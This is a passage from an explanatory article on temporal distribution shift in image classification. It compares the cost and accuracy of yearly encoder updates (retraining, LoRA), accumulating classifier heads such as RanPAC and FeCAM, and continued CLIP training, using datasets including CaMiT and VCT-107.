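Suppose two past years have equally many pictures, and W has a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring years and 0.64 between years two apart. With unlimited pictures, the latest year should get 90% of the weight. With five pictures for each kind (r = 0.2), it should get 70%. As pictures become scarcer, its best share approaches 50%, because the noise from small samples matters more than the age of the pictures.

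Three common methods are special cases of this rule: pooling all years equally, using mainly the latest year, and shrinking the weights by a constant factor with age. In practice, the team mixes the three and chooses the proportions by cross-validation, testing different mixtures on data held back from training.

They applied the method to the Wild-Time networks for the school portraits, training a new final layer on each network's embeddings. For the network trained in the ordinary way, accuracy on later years rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. Across eleven training methods, the largest gain was 5.6 points, and accuracy hardly changed for the networks trained with GroupDRO or the self-supervised method SwaV.

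A gain of three points for so little computing is useful, but accuracy is still far below the 94.6% that Yao's team reached by training on all years. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because it sets each new final layer against the original network. Part of the gain could come from retraining that layer, whatever weights the years had. A comparison with a new layer trained on equally weighted years would settle this. (In another of the team's experiments, on stock-market volatility, the method did about as well as weights that simply shrink with age.)

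### Updating the encoder every year

Lin and colleagues tried three ways of updating the car encoder from 2005–2007.

The first was to retrain all its weights. For each year, they assembled 1.9 million car crops without labels, 200,000 of them from that year and the rest from earlier ones. If there are N earlier years, each contributes

min(200,000, 1,700,000 / N)

crops. For the 2023 encoder, N is 18, so each earlier year contributes about 94,000. (Taken literally, this rule gives only 800,000 crops for 2008, because there are just three earlier years to draw on. The main text puts every set at 1.9 million.) Lin and colleagues describe this as training from scratch, but they also give the 2005–2007 encoder as the starting point. The second reading is more likely, since they cut the number of passes over the data from 200 to 60 and explain this by the earlier pretraining.

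In the LoRA version, the researchers trained only the added matrices, starting each year from the previous year's matrices and training on the new labels. The combined version added LoRA to the retrained encoder and used all labels up to the current year. In every case, they then built a new NCM head from that year's labelled crops, because averages computed with an old encoder don't fit the embeddings of a new one.

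These are the results for the smaller encoder, ViT-S. The losses follow by subtraction.

| Update | Same-year accuracy (%) | Earlier-year accuracy (%) | Later-year accuracy (%) | Later-year loss (points) | GPU hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 9.3 | 0 |
| LoRA once, on 2007 labels | 75.7 | 62.6 | 65.8 | 9.9 | 0 after the first year |
| Retraining | 69.0 | 59.9 | 55.4 | 13.6 | 18 |
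| LoRA every year | 88.3 | 80.4 | 71.1 | 17.2 | 0.3 |
| Retraining and LoRA | 90.2 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 17.2 | over 18 |

Retraining alone raises accuracy by 5.9 points on earlier years but leaves it 1.2 points lower on later years than no update at all, although Lin and colleagues say that accuracy increases on both. Retraining still does better in their significance test because the test covers the whole year matrix, and the gain on earlier years outweighs the small loss on later ones. That loss might be due to chance variation in training.

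Retraining the encoder probably helped so little because only about a tenth of the crops were new ones showing the latest designs, and none of the crops had labels to indicate which details separate one car model from another.

LoRA used far less computing and did much better, but not all of its advantage came from updating every year. A single adaptation on the 2007 labels added 9.2 points of accuracy on later years, and repeating it every year added another 5.3. The yearly updates added 12.6 points on the year of the update itself, so they help more with current pictures than with later ones. Adding full retraining to yearly LoRA raised accuracy by only about two points and took roughly 60 times as much computing.

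The updated classifiers also go out of date faster. With LoRA on the 2007 labels alone, the odds of a right answer are 38% lower for pictures from later years than for pictures from the same year, a drop similar to that of the other unchanging encoders. With yearly LoRA, the odds are 67% lower, presumably because the encoder has become closely fitted to the cars of the year it was last updated.

Some of this fit may be to individual cars, since photographs of the same car can appear in both the training and test sets. This overlap hardly affects an NCM average, but LoRA trains on each year's crops 20 times and could learn what a particular Pagani looks like. The same-year accuracy of 88.3% may therefore be somewhat too high. Later-year accuracy is less affected by the overlap, so it is the safer measure of what an update achieves.

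Yearly LoRA also worked on CLIP. With the larger ViT-B encoder, CLIP reached 71.9% on later years, slightly above the in-domain encoder's 70.0%. A developer who already has CLIP and gets new labels every year therefore seems to gain little from pretraining a car encoder if the head is a simple NCM. Lin and colleagues lacked the time and computing power to retrain the ViT-B encoders in full.

### Updating only the head

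With a frozen encoder, old embeddings stay valid, so a head can accumulate knowledge over the years. The simplest such head keeps a running average for each class:

new average = (n_old × old average + sum of the new embeddings) / (n_old + n_new)

Suppose the embedding were a single number, and 300 old pictures of the C3 averaged 20. After a redesign, 100 new pictures average 44. The running average becomes (300 × 20 + 100 × 44) / 400 = 26. If another 100 pictures of the new design arrive each year, the average rises to 29.6 in the second year and 32, halfway to the new design, in the third.

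The running average therefore changes slowly after a redesign, and for a while it is close to neither design. It still did better than a head built from a single year, partly because the old cars remain on the road. Storing a separate average for each generation of a car might avoid the delay, but Lin's team didn't try this.

They also tested three heads that store more than averages. FeCAM keeps a covariance matrix for each class and measures distance relative to how much the class's embeddings vary. In the earlier example of a Peugeot 207 photographed from an unusual angle, the embedding was (9, 2), the C3 average was (1, 0) and the Peugeot average was (−1, 2). Ordinary distance gave the wrong answer because the camera angle dominated it. If the standard deviation within each class is 6 for the first number and 0.5 for the second, the squared distance is (8/6)² + (2/0.5)² = 17.8 to the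 C3 average and (10/6)² + 0 = 2.8 to the Peugeot average, so FeCAM classifies the car correctly.

RanDumb turns each embedding into 10,000 numbers with a fixed random formula, which can make classes easier to separate. In this larger space, it keeps an average for each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share.

RanPAC also uses a random projection to 10,000 numbers, followed by a form of linear regression. If h is a projected embedding and y a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, it stores two running sums:

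G = the sum of hhᵀ over all pictures so far
C = the sum of hyᵀ over all pictures so far

For a new picture with projection h, the class scores are hᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹C, where λ is a constant that keeps the solution stable and I is the identity matrix. For a given λ, adding one year at a time gives exactly the same head as training on all years at once, because G and C are sums. The developer doesn't need to keep the old pictures, because their contributions stay in G and C.

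Lin and colleagues obtained these overall accuracies (in per cent) with ViT-B encoders. They adapted the encoders with LoRA only on the 2007 labels.

| Head | Numbers stored (millions) | In-domain with LoRA | CLIP with LoRA | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCM, one year | 0.15 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 26.1 |
| NCM, running average | 0.15 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 31.9 |
| FeCAM | 112 | 81.5 | 79.9 | 64.9 |
| RanDumb | 102 | 84.2 | 77.2 | 65.4 |
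| RanPAC | 102 | 87.8 | 80.3 | 70.8 |

The best heads store more numbers than the ViT-B encoder has weights (about 86 million). At four bytes per number, RanPAC needs about 400 megabytes. A server can hold that much, and only the machine that does the updates needs all of it. A device that just classifies pictures can store the product (G + λI)⁻¹C, which has 1.9 million numbers, and the random projection, which has 7.7 million.

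RanPAC's 87.8% comes partly from an easier task than the one-year heads faced. Each year's head has also learned from all the years before it, and nearly half of the cells in the year matrix test it on those earlier years. Lin and colleagues note that accuracy was often higher on past years than on the current one, because training on recent photographs of old cars also helps the head classify pictures from the past.

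The overall figure still implies a gain on later years. Of the 289 cells, 136 measure a head's accuracy on later years. Even if RanPAC had classified every picture from the same and earlier years correctly, those 136 cells would have to average at least 74.1% for overall accuracy to reach 87.8%. If it got 95% of the other pictures right, the later-year average would be about 80%. Without updates to the head, the same encoder scored 67.4%, and the best encoder update reached 73.0%.

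It is less clear how much of this gain comes from updating. Replacing one-year averages with running averages adds 6.1 points for the in-domain encoder, and replacing those with RanPAC adds another 15.7. Much of the second increase probably comes from a better classification rule, which would also have helped in 2007. Training a RanPAC head on a single year would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of updating, but there are no published results for such a head on CaMiT.

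The results don't show that updating the head is better than updating the encoder, because the updated encoders had only simple heads built from one year's labels. Nobody has combined a yearly LoRA update with RanPAC on these cars. That would take more storage, because G and C become useless when the encoder changes. The developer would have to keep the old labelled pictures and run them through the new encoder after each update.

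### The same heads on everyday objects

Accumulating heads helped less with the future in VCT-107. *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* tests several of them on frozen DINOv2 embeddings, adding one of the five periods at a time and measuring accuracy on all five after each step. Average accuracy was 92.6% for running averages, 94.3% for FeCAM and 94.8% for RanPAC, compared with 94.1% for a linear probe trained on all pictures collected so far. The updated heads recovered accuracy on past periods, but the team found them ineffective for future ones.

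On CaMiT, by contrast, the accumulated knowledge also helped on later years. The two results are compatible, because old cars stay on the road and similar models are hard enough to tell apart that extra examples of any age help. In VCT-107, 200 pictures per class already give an accuracy above 90%, and more old pictures give the head little information about what laptops will look like in three years.

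The team also say that these heads need at least 250 times less memory than storing pictures. That is correct for FeCAM compared with storing every picture, but RanPAC needs only about 150 times less. Both figures assume that the developer stores whole pictures, but with a frozen encoder the developer could store only the embeddings. For 107,000 training pictures with 768 numbers each, that is 82 million numbers, fewer than the 108 million for RanPAC. Accuracy is therefore a stronger reason than memory to use RanPAC on this dataset.

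### Continuing to train CLIP

The usual way to update a large generalist model is to train a new one from scratch on all the data. Garg and colleagues tested a method that takes less compute, which they call replay. Each year, they continued training from the latest weights on a mixture of new and old image–caption pairs.

Let C be the compute allotted to one year's data. Training from scratch uses C in the first year, 2C in the second and so on, because there is more data each time. Over T years, this adds up to T(T + 1)/2 × C. Continued training uses C every year, or T × C in total, which is less by a factor of (T + 1)/2. That factor is 4 for the largest dataset, which has seven yearly steps, and 2.5 for two smaller datasets with four steps each.

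The savings therefore follow from how the team set the budgets. Their experimental finding is that accuracy hardly suffers, as these results at the second-largest scale show:

| Training each year | Total cost | Retrieval, earlier years (%) | Retrieval, same year (%) | Retrieval, later years (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on new data only | 7C | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
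| Continue on new data and an equal amount of old data | 7C | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 | 47.7 |
| Continue on new data and all old data | 7C | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 | 48.9 |
| Start from scratch on all data | 28C | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 | 53.6 |

The gap on ImageNet is larger than on retrieval, but the team closed most of it by using about 50% more compute for continued training. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 53.0%, and training from scratch every year still takes 2.7 times as much compute. Training normally begins with a warm-up, in which the size of the adjustments grows gradually. Skipping the warm-up after the first year raised same-year retrieval by 4.3 points.

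These savings apply only to a developer who wants a new model every year. Training a single model from scratch at the end of the seven years would use 7C, the same as continued training.

Replaying old data made a large difference on earlier years but almost none on later ones. All four methods scored between 41.1% and 41.8% on later years, even though one used four times as much computing as the others. On a much smaller dataset of Reddit images, replaying all the old data raised later-year retrieval from 27.5% to 33.4%. When data are scarce, old examples help because they teach general skills, much as extra car pictures do for the heads on CaMiT. Once there is enough data to learn those skills, adding more old data doesn't improve results on later years.

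### How often to update

Updating lets a classifier catch up with changes, but even the best updates left it less accurate on pictures from later years than on those from the current year, so one good update can't replace regular ones. With yearly LoRA, the ViT-S car classifier lost 17.2 points of accuracy over an average of six years, or about 2.9 points per year if the loss is steady.

A simple model shows how to weigh this loss against the cost. Suppose accuracy falls by s points per year after an update, a point of accuracy is worth v dollars per year, and an update costs c dollars. With an update every t years, the classifier is on average st/2 points below its best, so the yearly cost is

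v × st/2 + c/t

This is lowest when t = √(2c/(vs)). If s is 3, v is $1,000 and c is $6,000, the best interval between updates is two years. If the objects change four times as fast, the best interval falls to one year. The best update frequency therefore grows with the square root of the speed of change.

This result fits the VCT-107 team's recommendation to set the update rate by type of class. For cars, it is better to time updates by launch dates than by a fixed schedule, because a redesign can make one class out of date while another, such as the 2CV, stays the same. With running averages or FeCAM, a developer can update the C3 alone and leave the other 189 car models unchanged.

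Training is unlikely to be the most expensive part of an update. Lin and colleagues used about 4,100 GPU hours to build CaMiT, mostly for filtering and labelling with Qwen, and paid another $639 for GPT-4o's answers. Spread over 19 years of photographs, that is about 216 GPU hours per year, compared with 0.3 hours for a LoRA update. Some of that time went into pictures that were never labelled, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the training time.

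A real yearly update would also face a labelling problem that these experiments avoided. Lin's team labelled all their photographs at the end, when Qwen and GPT-4o could already have learned about the 2016 C3. A developer updating the classifier in 2016 would have needed labels for a car that had just appeared. Automatic labelling works worst for new cars, so people would probably have to label the first pictures of each new design.
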